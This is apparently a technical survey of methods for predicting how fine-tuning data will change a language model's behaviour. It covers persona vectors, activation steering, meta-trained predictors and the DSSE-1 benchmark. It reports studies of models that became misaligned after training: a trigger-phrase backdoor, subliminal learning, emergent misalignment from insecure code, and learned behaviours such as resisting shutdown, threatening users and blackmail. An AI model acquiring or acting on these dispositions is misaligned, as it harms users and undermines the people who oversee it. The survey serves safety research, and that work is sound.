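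Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and it gives a score for a dataset in four steps:

1. Write pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
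2. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer. Subtract the mean for the answers without the trait from the mean for the answers with it, and scale the result to length 1. This is the persona vector v.
3. For each training prompt xᵢ, have the unmodified model write its own answer, yᵢ′. Record the average activations for the training answer, a(xᵢ, yᵢ), and for the model's own answer, a(xᵢ, yᵢ′).
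4. Average the differences along v:

projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]·v

Comparing the training answers with the model's own answers removes the traits that the prompts would have produced anyway. For example, if a dataset consists of requests for birthday messages, even a very candid model will write warmly, so warm training answers teach it little new.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose flattering answers have mean activations of (4, 3) and candid ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The dataset has two examples:

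| Example | Training answer | Its projection | Model's own answer | Its projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The projection difference is the average of 2.2 and 0.2, or 1.2. This number means nothing by itself. But suppose the team has already fine-tuned the same model on four other datasets, with projection differences of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and flattery rose by 1, 4, 12 and 15 percentage points. The correlation is 0.98, and the best straight line is

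rise = 0.5 + 10 × projection difference

For the new dataset, the line predicts a rise of 12.5 points.

Runjin Chen's team tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They fine-tuned both models on datasets that showed a trait openly or had other flaws, such as wrong maths, and measured how far each model had moved along each persona vector. This movement had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed the trait. Measuring it requires the finished model, but the projection difference can be calculated without that model and also tracked the trait scores after training.

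Movement along one trait's vector still correlated with the expression of a different trait, at 0.34 to 0.86. So part of the success comes from some datasets making a model worse in every respect. The decomposed forecaster had a similar weakness, since it gave each dataset nearly the same score for every failure mode.

Averaging can also hide the fact that a trait appears only under certain conditions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning a model on 500 examples with a trigger phrase and a malicious answer, mixed with 500 ordinary examples without the phrase. The model showed the trait strongly when the phrase appeared and stayed close to its original behaviour otherwise. If the ordinary answers resemble the model's own, the projection difference for the whole dataset is about half the value for the triggered examples. That average would wrongly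 suggest a moderate change both with and without the phrase. Calculating separate scores for prompts with and without the phrase might reveal the pattern, but somebody would have to think of dividing them that way.

### Adding the data to the model's activations

A persona vector requires examples of the trait, but *From Data to Behavior* proposes a method that uses only the training data and some test questions. It targets subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. To make such data, researchers might tell a model to love pandas, have it answer unrelated prompts, and delete every answer that refers to pandas. Another model trained on the remaining answers can still become more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal.

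The method first averages the data's activations at each layer:

h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation at the last token of training example i. The unmodified model then answers the test questions with this average added to its own activations, a:

a′ = a + α·h

α sets the strength of the addition. The forecast is the rate at which the altered model shows the behaviour. On one GPU, making the forecast took roughly 20% as long as LoRA training, ranging from 10% to 27% depending on the model and dataset.

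The test asked three models for their favourite animal, place or leader. The table shows how often each answer appeared.

| Model and preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, panda | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
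| Qwen2.5-32B, New York | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, panda | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, New York | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK on Qwen3-14B are close, but two others miss by more than 75 points. The average error across the eight cases is 28 points, compared with 31 when assuming that training changes nothing. The forecasts get the direction right in six cases, but always predicting an increase would have been right in seven.

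The forecast for New York on Qwen3-14B was unlikely to be right because of how the researchers chose α. They tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the strongest result is always at least the original rate, so the method can't forecast a decrease. Ordinary control data also cut Qwen3-14B's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so almost any fine-tuning may have had that effect.

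The method did better at telling the biased data from ordinary data. On Qwen3-14B, all four forecasts for the biased datasets exceeded the threshold for a meaningful change, and none of the forecasts for ordinary data did. GPT-4o failed to detect the bias from the text, even when given a description of subliminal learning and a list of signs of pro-Reagan sentiment. But the threshold varies by model and task, so a team would need a reliable way to set it before training on new data.

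The researchers also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts, starting from 40.75%.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions that mention safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Ordinary instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method's average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It correctly ranked the second instruction dataset as riskier than the first. It also forecast almost the same rate for secure and insecure code, which was roughly right for these attack prompts. The prompts don't test for the broad misalignment that made the insecure code notable, so we can't tell whether the method could have predicted that misalignment.

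α is again a problem here. For the instructions without safety topics, the forecast is 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3, where the output turns into nonsense. A team could choose α by fitting it to the outcomes of past runs and then keep it fixed for new ones, but the published forecasts don't test this.

### What preferred answers have in common

In preference optimization, each prompt comes with two contrasting answers, so a team can directly compare the model's activations on them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and the preference pairs in Dolci, using a sparse autoencoder like the one used for the SAE-based Transferability Score.

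They first group SAE dimensions that tend to be active together into clusters that correspond to concepts such as religion or refusal. Next, they group the answer pairs by the concepts in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. Within each group of pairs, they measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the data.

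Suppose 30% of preferred answers and 45% of rejected answers to dangerous requests contain a refusal, a gap of −15 points. If the gap in the rest of the data is −2 points, the score is −13, which suggests that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. The predicted changes in concepts matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9. A second version, which groups the data by the content of the *prompts*, had an R² of 0.58. This version is meant to find more local effects, and many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

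The first version also revealed a problem that nobody had planted. Some of the preferred answers in Dolci comply with unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after training, though it also refused fewer harmless ones. Preference optimization on Dolci also reduced refusals in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The second version found pairs that reward sycophantic answers to speculative physics questions. After training, the model became more sycophantic on such questions, but its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, so it would have been a mistake to treat the physics result as a forecast of broader sycophancy.

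Another group of pairs rewarded dubious fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues removed the examples they could identify, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in the model's earlier SFT data. The preference data alone was therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depended on what the model had learned before.

The R² of 0.9 is for predicted changes in the SAE's own concepts on prompts from the same dataset, and both the prediction and the outcome come from that SAE. This makes it weaker evidence for forecasting behaviour than it appears. Predicting how often the model will deceive someone on an unrelated subject is much harder.

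### Value changes and the refusal factor

Another group of researchers tried to predict how training changes a model's values, and found that a single factor could explain much of their success. Their test has 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A judge model labels which value each answer favours, and the researchers use these results to rank the values.

They tracked OLMo-3-7B throughout its training. Values such as responsiveness to trauma rose in the ranking during SFT. Safety-related values fell during preference optimization, which is consistent with the drop in refusals that Bhalla and colleagues found on Dolci.

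To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example in three ways:

- **Activations:** the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer for SFT, or between the preferred and rejected answers for preference optimization.
- **Gradients:** the direction in which training on the example would push the activations.
- **Text embeddings:** the same comparison of answers, using a separate model that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers. This version makes no use of the model being trained.

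Each value was represented in the same way, using example answers that favour or oppose it. A value's score is its average alignment with the training examples. Values with higher scores are predicted to rise more.

The rank correlations between predicted and actual changes were mostly positive across several models and datasets, although the researchers call the overall results somewhat inconclusive. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better than embeddings for preference optimization, but embeddings worked better for SFT. The most important exception here was a dataset of buggy code. The embeddings reflected only ordinary programming questions and didn't predict the resulting fall in safety-related values, while the activations gave a moderate correlation. Using one percent of a dataset gave similar predictions.

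For some values, the answer that most favours the value is usually a refusal, such as declining to copy a book out of respect for intellectual property. If training makes a model refuse more often, dozens of values will rise together, and a method that has detected only the increase in refusals will appear to have predicted all of them.

To see how much refusals mattered, the researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable answers that were refusals. These scores alone often matched the actual changes about as well as the predictions did, though using them to predict changes requires knowing whether refusals will increase or decrease. The activations and embeddings could often predict that direction, which is useful in itself. The researchers then rewrote the test so that neither the questions nor the sample answers led to refusals. Some correlation remained,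 but changes in values still partly followed the old refusal scores, so a broader tendency towards caution seems to connect them.

The method failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. It predicted a safer model because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. But both kinds of answer were less safe than what OLMo would have written itself, and training made OLMo less safe. Comparing the preferred answers with OLMo's own, as the persona-vector method does, might have predicted the direction of the change correctly.

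### Predicting which answers will change

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning, using the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning. For each question, they measured the activation's squared projection onto each of 150 random directions. They then used these measurements in a linear regression, with the same kind of penalty as a datamodel, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

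| Training data and test questions | Error when always predicting the average | Error of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, 1,414 everyday questions | 26.5 | 19.7 to 20.6 |
| Risky financial advice, 320 questions about harm | 24.1 | 16.4 to 17.5 |
| Insecure code, 320 questions about harm | 24.0 | 18.6 to 20.8 |

The R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model. This suggests that some questions are vulnerable for reasons that go back to pretraining.

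The regression does not yet forecast a new run. Zhang and colleagues held out questions, not runs, so it was fitted using the finished model's scores on other questions. Its features also come only from the test questions, so they would be identical for a harmless dataset and a harmful one. The regression could reduce testing after training by estimating the model's scores on untested questions. Even for that purpose, a regression on the questions' wording would be a fairer baseline than the average, since the activations may mainly reflect each question's subject.

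A second measurement, by Zhang and colleagues, does take the training data into account. It is the overlap between a test question's activations and those of the training prompts. When the overlap was greater, the two sets of activations tended to move in more similar directions during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for an overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The measurement might help a team find test questions close to its training data, where conditional misalignment is most likely to appear, but it predicts how activations will move, not whether the answer will be harmful.

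To make a forecast, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer to each test question and calculated how much the first training step on a dataset would shift probability towards the misaligned one. The calculated shift correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shift by later points in training, up to step 375.

But most of that correlation comes from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the data. Across questions, the readings for insecure code had a correlation of 0.99 with those for the same code presented as teaching material. On average, the insecure version pushed about 7% harder towards misaligned answers. That difference disappeared or reversed in the finished models' written answers, of which between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

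### Turning a score into a forecast

These scores are not probabilities, and a high score does not necessarily indicate a problem. In Nadaf's experiment, the first step on ordinary chat data pushed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code did. A team that looked only at the chat data could easily have mistaken it for harmful data. To interpret a score, a team needs the scores and outcomes of other datasets on the same model.

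The hospital needs to know whether its dataset is riskier than another one. Most of the correlations above don't show this, because they compare concepts, values or questions *within* one run and so show only which of these will change most. The persona-vector experiments do compare datasets, so they come closest to what is needed for prediction.

With enough past runs, a team can convert a score into a probability. In the flattery example, the line predicted a rise of 12.5 points. Suppose such predictions have normally distributed errors, with a typical error of 4 points on datasets kept out of the fit. The chance that flattery will rise by more than 10 points is then about 73%. If the typical error is 10 points, the chance is about 60%. Four past runs are far too few to estimate that error, so the team would have no reason to trust either figure. The runs also need to include harmless datasets,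 as well as different recipes, because a projection difference is the same at any learning rate.

Activation scores could also be added as features to a regression like the decomposed forecaster's, which gave much better probabilities than a frontier model given the same features.

Customers of closed models can't calculate these scores because they don't have the weights. For these models, Chen and colleagues' closest substitute for the *From Data to Behavior* signal was the rate of misaligned replies before training. That rate alone had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing.

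An outsider could calculate the scores on an open model and hope that they carry over to the closed one. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this would often work for datasets with obvious effects but would be least reliable for those with surprising effects, which reading the text also fails to predict. The company that owns the closed model could run the calculation on the model itself and give its customers a forecast without releasing the weights.

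## Training a model to predict its own generalization

Adding a dataset's average activation to a model is one way to imitate training on that dataset. A simpler way is to put some of the examples in the prompt. The hospital could paste in thirty of its clinical questions and answers, add an unrelated question about money or family, and see whether the answer differs from the model's usual one. This takes seconds and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

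In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt. If the examples translate English words into French, the model will translate the next word too, much as it would after fine-tuning. But forecasting side effects requires questions *unlike* the examples, and on those, in-context learning and fine-tuning often give different results. For instance, emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning on insecure code but generally not when the model only reads such code in its prompt, so a team that tested the dataset only in the prompt would have approved it.

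### How different the two kinds of learning are

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for 24 traits, such as cooperation and a liking for risk. They strengthened one trait at a time, either by SFT on 50 example answers or by putting eight examples in the prompt, and recorded how the other traits changed. The table shows how well signals predicted the changes caused by SFT.

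| Signal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SFT for the same trait on other models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base version of Qwen3.5-9B | 0.67 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of its own changes | 0.23 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B | 0.16 |

Putting examples in the prompt predicted the outcome of fine-tuning well for the base model but was almost useless for its instruction-tuned version. Perhaps a base model continues the pattern in the prompt, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to stay a helpful assistant whatever the prompt contains. A system prompt is a better low-compute test for instruction-tuned models, but someone has to know which trait to name in it.

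Prompting can also bring out misbehaviour on different questions than fine-tuning does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, put eight evil answers to general questions in the prompts of four models. The models' answers to other questions scored 17.5 out of 100 for evil on average, compared with 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more evil when the question's activations were closer to those of the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between evil and distance. With the examples in the prompt, the correlation was +0.43. The two conditions used different examples, though, which may explain some of the reversal.

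Putting training examples in a prompt can sometimes produce generalization similar to that from fine-tuning on them. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. They concede that this is largely role-play, since the models often interpret the prompt as a request to adopt a character. The method failed, even with 90 examples, on three other datasets known to cause odd generalization when used for fine-tuning (German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names).

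In-context learning also differs from fine-tuning in more than strength. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models often generalize *more* flexibly from facts in the prompt than from the same facts in training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on artificial languages, the biases of the two methods became less alike as models learned the language better with both. Adding more examples to the prompt may therefore not make in-context learning a closer match for fine-tuning.

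### One training step

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by Anthropic, tried to close it by training. They keep the examples in the prompt but teach the model to answer as it *would* after fine-tuning on them. One step goes like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model M on a dataset of slightly harmful career advice. Call the result M′.
2. Ask M′ a question from another domain, such as how much to invest. Suppose it tells the user to go all-in on the stock market.
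3. Show the original M a few random questions and answers from the career dataset, followed by the investment question. M declines to give unethical advice.
4. Adjust M's weights to make the answer from M′ more likely after this prompt.

If D is the career dataset, q the investment question and y the answer from M′, the step reduces

−log p(y | samples from D, q)

and training repeats it over many datasets and questions. Qiu and colleagues call this meta-training, because each example summarizes a whole fine-tuning run. Afterwards, a team can show the meta-trained model samples from a new dataset and get the answers that M would supposedly give after training on it.

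The predictor outputs text, unlike a regression, which outputs numbers. To forecast how often a behaviour will occur, the team samples many answers from the predictor and scores them with the same judge it would use on a finished model. The team can also check the answers for a behaviour that nobody had thought of when the predictor was trained.

Qiu and colleagues had two main reasons to expect this to work. First, much of what fine-tuning does may be to move a model between a limited number of characters, which should be fairly easy to learn. Second, models might already be able to anticipate their own behaviour, in which case the training would only have to bring that ability out.

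Each of their experiments used 100 domains, 50 for meta-training and 50 for evaluation. Any domain can supply the fine-tuning data or the test questions, which makes 10,000 ordered pairs. They meta-trained on the 2,500 pairs in which both domains came from the first 50, and evaluated on the other pairs, where the fine-tuning data, the test questions or both were new. One fine-tuned copy can answer questions from every domain, so the 2,500 pairs need only 50 runs. These take 3 GPU-hours each, or 150 GPU-hours in total. However, with only 50 runs, the model learns from only 50 datasets.

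### Baselines made from shuffled outcomes

In the bad-advice experiments, a judge rated how evil the forecast and real answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The error for each pair of domains is the difference between the two ratings, and Qiu and colleagues report the RMSE over all pairs.

A low error could be misleading if some test questions draw out bad answers whatever the training data. To check for this, they built two baselines from the true outcomes. One keeps the test domain fixed and shuffles the outcomes among the fine-tuning datasets. The other keeps the dataset fixed and shuffles the outcomes among the test domains. Here is a small made-up case:

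| Fine-tuned on | Score on finance questions | Score on cooking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad career advice | 60 | 20 |
| Bad sports advice | 64 | 24 |

Swapping the scores between datasets gives errors of only 4 points, while swapping them between test domains gives errors of 40. The choice of dataset therefore barely affects the scores. A predictor could look excellent by learning only that finance questions get worse answers than cooking questions, so the experiment can't show whether a method can predict a dataset's effect from its contents.

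Now suppose the sports model had scored 10 on finance and 50 on cooking. Swapping between datasets would give errors of 50 and 30 points, and swapping between test domains would give errors of 40 points. Only a predictor that used both the dataset and the questions could do well.

These baselines use the outcomes of completed runs, which gives them an advantage over any real forecaster, but they may still be too easy to beat. Qiu and colleagues' description fits two versions of the shuffle. If it swaps whole scores at random, its RMSE is √2 (about 1.4) times that of always predicting the average score in that test domain, so a method could beat the shuffle but do worse than predicting the average. If it mixes individual answers before scoring them, the resulting scores are already close to the average.

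### Bad advice and trivia

The method failed on bad advice with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its errors were larger than those of both shuffled baselines, mostly because its predicted scores were too high or too low overall. Correlation ignores that problem, and by that measure the method beat the shuffle among test domains but not the shuffle among datasets, whose correlation was nearly perfect. The kind of bad advice used in training made almost no difference for a model this small, so the failure is only weak evidence against the method.

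With Qwen3-4B, another base model, the meta-trained model had smaller errors than both shuffled baselines, and than the untrained model with the same prompt, on all three groups of new pairs. Beating the untrained model is encouraging because the results of Hunter and colleagues suggest that prompting is a fairly good guide for base models.

The test was still easy. The new domains were areas of advice much like those used in training, and all the datasets seem to have contained slightly bad advice. Wang and colleagues had already found that bad advice in many domains causes broad misalignment and that good advice doesn't. A model could do well by learning to expect bad answers everywhere, with some adjustment for the subject. A better test would include harmless datasets too.

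Qiu and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own result, which is that anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess the rest. They therefore ran a second experiment on trivial preferences with no obvious connection, such as a favourite dinner, the number of books read in a year or the way to apologize. With Qwen3-14B, the method again did well on both error and correlation. But the effects were still fairly easy to guess. For example, a model trained to name artist as its dream job became more likely to handle stress with creative activities.

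### The surprising cases

The researchers' main reservation is that they never tested the method on generalization that people find surprising. They tried to create such cases with hundreds of small datasets, including facts about historical figures that don't identify the person, relations learned in one direction and tested in the other, and nine examples from earlier work by Betley's team. None produced a truly unpredictable effect in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They suspect the models were too small, since Betley's team used much larger ones, but they ran out of time to check.

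One example came close. They trained Qwen3-4B to name places by their old German names, such as Danzig, and then asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive. Before fine-tuning, the model answered Ukraine and Russia; afterwards, it answered Poland and Germany. A meta-trained model predicted that the fine-tuned model would answer Belgium and Montenegro. This was a hard test, because the meta-trained model had learned from very different pairs of domains, but its forecast was no help. Somebody who knows the history might have guessed even this effect.

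So the method works in cases where a person could probably have made the forecast, and nobody knows whether it works in harder cases. The datasets of Ye and colleagues, which have surprising effects on small models, could be used to test this. The training pairs may also need to come from the model whose generalization is being predicted. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that some models don't show subliminal learning, and that its strength in the others depends on the trait and the task.

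Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing training datasets for which the prompted and fine-tuned answers differ most. This would focus the fine-tuning budget on cases the model gets wrong, but someone still has to find datasets with surprising effects first.

### Does it help that the model predicts itself?

The idea that a model has an advantage in predicting itself goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better at it than other models trained to predict them. Later evidence is much less favourable. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models on questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. All three improved, but a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did. Between Qwen and the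 third model, self-prediction did have an advantage on one type of question.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would show behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 on average with what they did. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models' self-predictions therefore seem to reflect how AI assistants usually behave, with little information specific to each model. This fits the below-chance self-forecasts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

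Qiu and colleagues could have tested this by meta-training a different model on the same outcomes. If that model did equally well, a customer of a closed model could fine-tune it on various datasets, record its answers and train an open model to predict them.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly describe the model as it was before. A team using meta-training can avoid this problem by keeping the predictor separate and doing the real fine-tuning on the original M. Choosing the right training method may be harder. In experiments by Zeng, Assis and Wang, SFT on one type of question gave poor results on other types, while reinforcement learning generalized better. Qiu and colleagues used SFT. They expect that their model, perhaps after a little more training, can answer plain-language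 questions such as what would happen if it were trained on insecure code, but they haven't tested this.

### Forecasting a model that stays the same

Predicting a model's behaviour is easier when nobody is about to change its weights, because the labels need no fine-tuning runs. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The forecaster reads one prompt with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts one of two things:

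- **Rerun consistency** is the chance that the model would give the same answer again. The label comes from running the model ten times on the prompt.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much the answer depends on a particular part of the prompt. The label comes from deleting that part and running the model ten more times. If the original answer appeared in all ten runs before and only three after, the sensitivity is 0.7.

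The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, with a small added network that outputs the prediction. For Qwen3.5-2B, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true rerun consistency, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 given the same text. For counterfactual sensitivity, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.52. The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute.

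Levy and colleagues found that starting from the model's own weights worked better than starting from random ones. They didn't try starting from another trained model, so the result doesn't show an advantage for self-prediction.

The forecaster did not generalize well to new datasets, even though its labels were easy to collect. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation for rerun consistency was 0.57 on the kinds of task used in training. When Levy and colleagues left one of the three datasets out of training, the correlation on that dataset was between 0.005 and 0.24. Training for up to about 600 more steps on the new dataset raised it to between 0.19 and 0.54. The data for those steps can be collected by asking an unchanged model more questions, but a team adapting a meta-trained model to a new kind of dataset would have to carry out more fine-tuning runs.

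Anthropic has also trained a single LoRA adapter across many fine-tuned models so that each model describes its implanted behaviour when asked. Like meta-training, this method uses many runs, but the team can only ask a model what changed after its fine-tuning run has finished.

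## Testing a predictor on new data, new models and surprising cases

Like Levy and colleagues' forecaster, several other predictors have done much worse on data unlike the data they were fitted to. A predictor's score therefore means little without knowing how the test runs differ from the runs used to fit it.

### Six tests, from easiest to hardest

Suppose the hospital group has records of a few hundred runs and fits a predictor to most of them. It can then test the predictor on runs that are new in one of six ways.

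| New in the test runs | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Seed | The predictor has the right average for runs it has, in effect, already seen |
| Recipe | It captures how settings such as the learning rate change the effect of familiar data |
| Dataset | It can estimate the effect of unfamiliar data from the data's content |
| Base model | Data affects different models in similar ways |
| Stronger base model | The pattern continues beyond the range of past models |
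| Training method | The pattern isn't specific to one method, such as SFT |

A test on new seeds mostly measures seed noise, which limits accuracy in all the harder tests too.

Holding out one end of the range, such as all runs with the highest learning rate, tests a predictor on new recipes better than holding out random settings, because predictors, especially boosted trees, can fail just outside the range of their training data. This test isn't possible with many meta-datasets because every run used the same recipe.

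In practice, the hospital will be working with new datasets. A shortened or noisier copy of an old dataset hardly counts as new, but a new mixture of old data can. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports another case of the dilution effect, in which a model was trained on examples of cheating at coding tasks. Under the prompt used with those examples, they made the model more misaligned only when the other four fifths of the data were clean examples.

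To test a predictor on new base models, the team should hold out a whole family, since two sizes of Qwen are very similar. Holding out the strongest models is closest to real use because the next model is usually stronger than any in the records. The forecaster that reads the training data was tested on the strongest models and on new datasets at the same time.

Testing a predictor on new models and new datasets at the same time takes more runs than it seems. If 12 models have each been trained on 20 datasets, there are 240 runs. Setting aside three models and five datasets leaves 135 runs for the fit and only 15 in which both the model and the dataset are new. The other 90 runs also have to stay out of the fit. Half of them pair a new model with a familiar dataset and half pair a familiar model with a new dataset, so comparing the errors on the two halves shows which change causes them.

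### How related runs inflate a score

Suppose a meta-dataset has 40 datasets with five seeds each, and the behaviour rate has a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets and 3 points between seeds. A predictor ignores the content of the data and uses the average of past runs on each dataset as its prediction. If the team holds out a random fifth of the runs, this predictor has a typical error of about 3.4 points and an R² of 0.90. If the team instead holds out a fifth of the *datasets*, the predictor can only give the overall average, so its error rises to 10.6 points and its R² falls to about zero.

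Exact copies are easy to find, but datasets can also be related because the same model wrote their answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied why removing bad examples from Gemini's SFT data often fails to remove a bad trait. They traced two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Datasets on unrelated subjects may therefore have similar side effects if they share a teacher. A team should record the teacher for every run and hold out all of a teacher's datasets together.

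Using a language model as the forecaster introduces another kind of leakage. If its pretraining data included reports of the insecure-code experiments, a correct forecast for insecure code may just reflect memorized results. The test datasets should be newer than the forecaster's training data.

Related runs also reduce the effective sample size of a test, because a predictor tends to be right or wrong about all of them together. To get an accurate confidence interval, the team should resample whole datasets and models, not individual runs.

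### Rules that any predictor must beat

Some very simple rules have done embarrassingly well against the methods in earlier sections.

| Rule | How well it has done |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes after training | Nearly matched the average error of forecasts made by adding the data's activations |
| Each behaviour keeps its base rate | Ranked cases better than 17 prompted frontier models |
| The larger model wins | Beat LogME on image models |
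| The last measured value stays | Hard to beat on noisy rewards |
| The most similar past run repeats itself | Likely to do well whenever related runs are on both sides of a split |

The raw result of a small trial run also belongs on the list. *Predictable Scaling* (Pan Zhong, 2026) compared three ways of predicting how full-size recommendation models would perform from scaled-down versions. Using the small model's result unchanged gave an error within the variation between repeated full-size runs. The most elaborate method reduced the average error by about 15%, which Zhong calls indicative. When a simple rule's error is that close to the noise, it takes many repeated runs to show that another method is better. A fine-tuning team could have the same problem, although Zhong's study did not involve language models or predict a behaviour.

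### A test set of unexpected effects

Even a strict split can be too easy a test if anyone could guess the outcomes, for example that training on bad medical advice leads a model to give other bad advice. Ye and colleagues cite a real case of a surprising effect, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. But researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects, too few to test a predictor properly.

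Ye and colleagues' collection, DSSE-1, has 6,575. They used automated search to find small, ordinary-looking datasets, usually of 150 questions and answers, that make Qwen3-1.7B show one of eight behaviours more often after training. The behaviours are encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the 19th century, becoming upset under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

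To measure how surprising each effect is, Ye and colleagues had three frontier models read each dataset and pick a behaviour from the list of eight. All three were wrong on 20% of the datasets. In a harder version, one model could name any four side effects, and its best guess clearly matched the real one for only 19% of the datasets.

The three models answered questions that presupposed every dataset had an effect. Ye and colleagues had left out a "none of the above" option because models chose it too often in an early trial. This is a serious gap for the hospital, which first needs to know whether its data will do anything bad at all. A predictor could do very well on DSSE-1 and still raise false alarms about harmless data, so a full test also needs ordinary datasets with measured outcomes.

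Many of the effects are also small. The untrained model never threatened users or spoke as if from the 19th century, so a dataset qualified for either behaviour if just three answers, out of 96 or 81, showed some trace of it. The threshold also comes from the untrained model rather than from one trained on harmless data, so some of the increases may be due to fine-tuning in general.

DSSE-1 also needs a careful split into training and test sets. Ye and colleagues drew one group of 256 candidate datasets for the behaviour "threatening the user" from a pool of only 251 answers, so two datasets in that group share about 90 of their 150 answers on average. Most of the collection has almost no overlap of this kind, but large groups of datasets still share a teacher. Holding out whole behaviours avoids much of this sharing, but DSSE-1 has only eight behaviours. A follow-up release, DSSE-1.1, has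 18.

### Researchers and a frontier model on the same datasets

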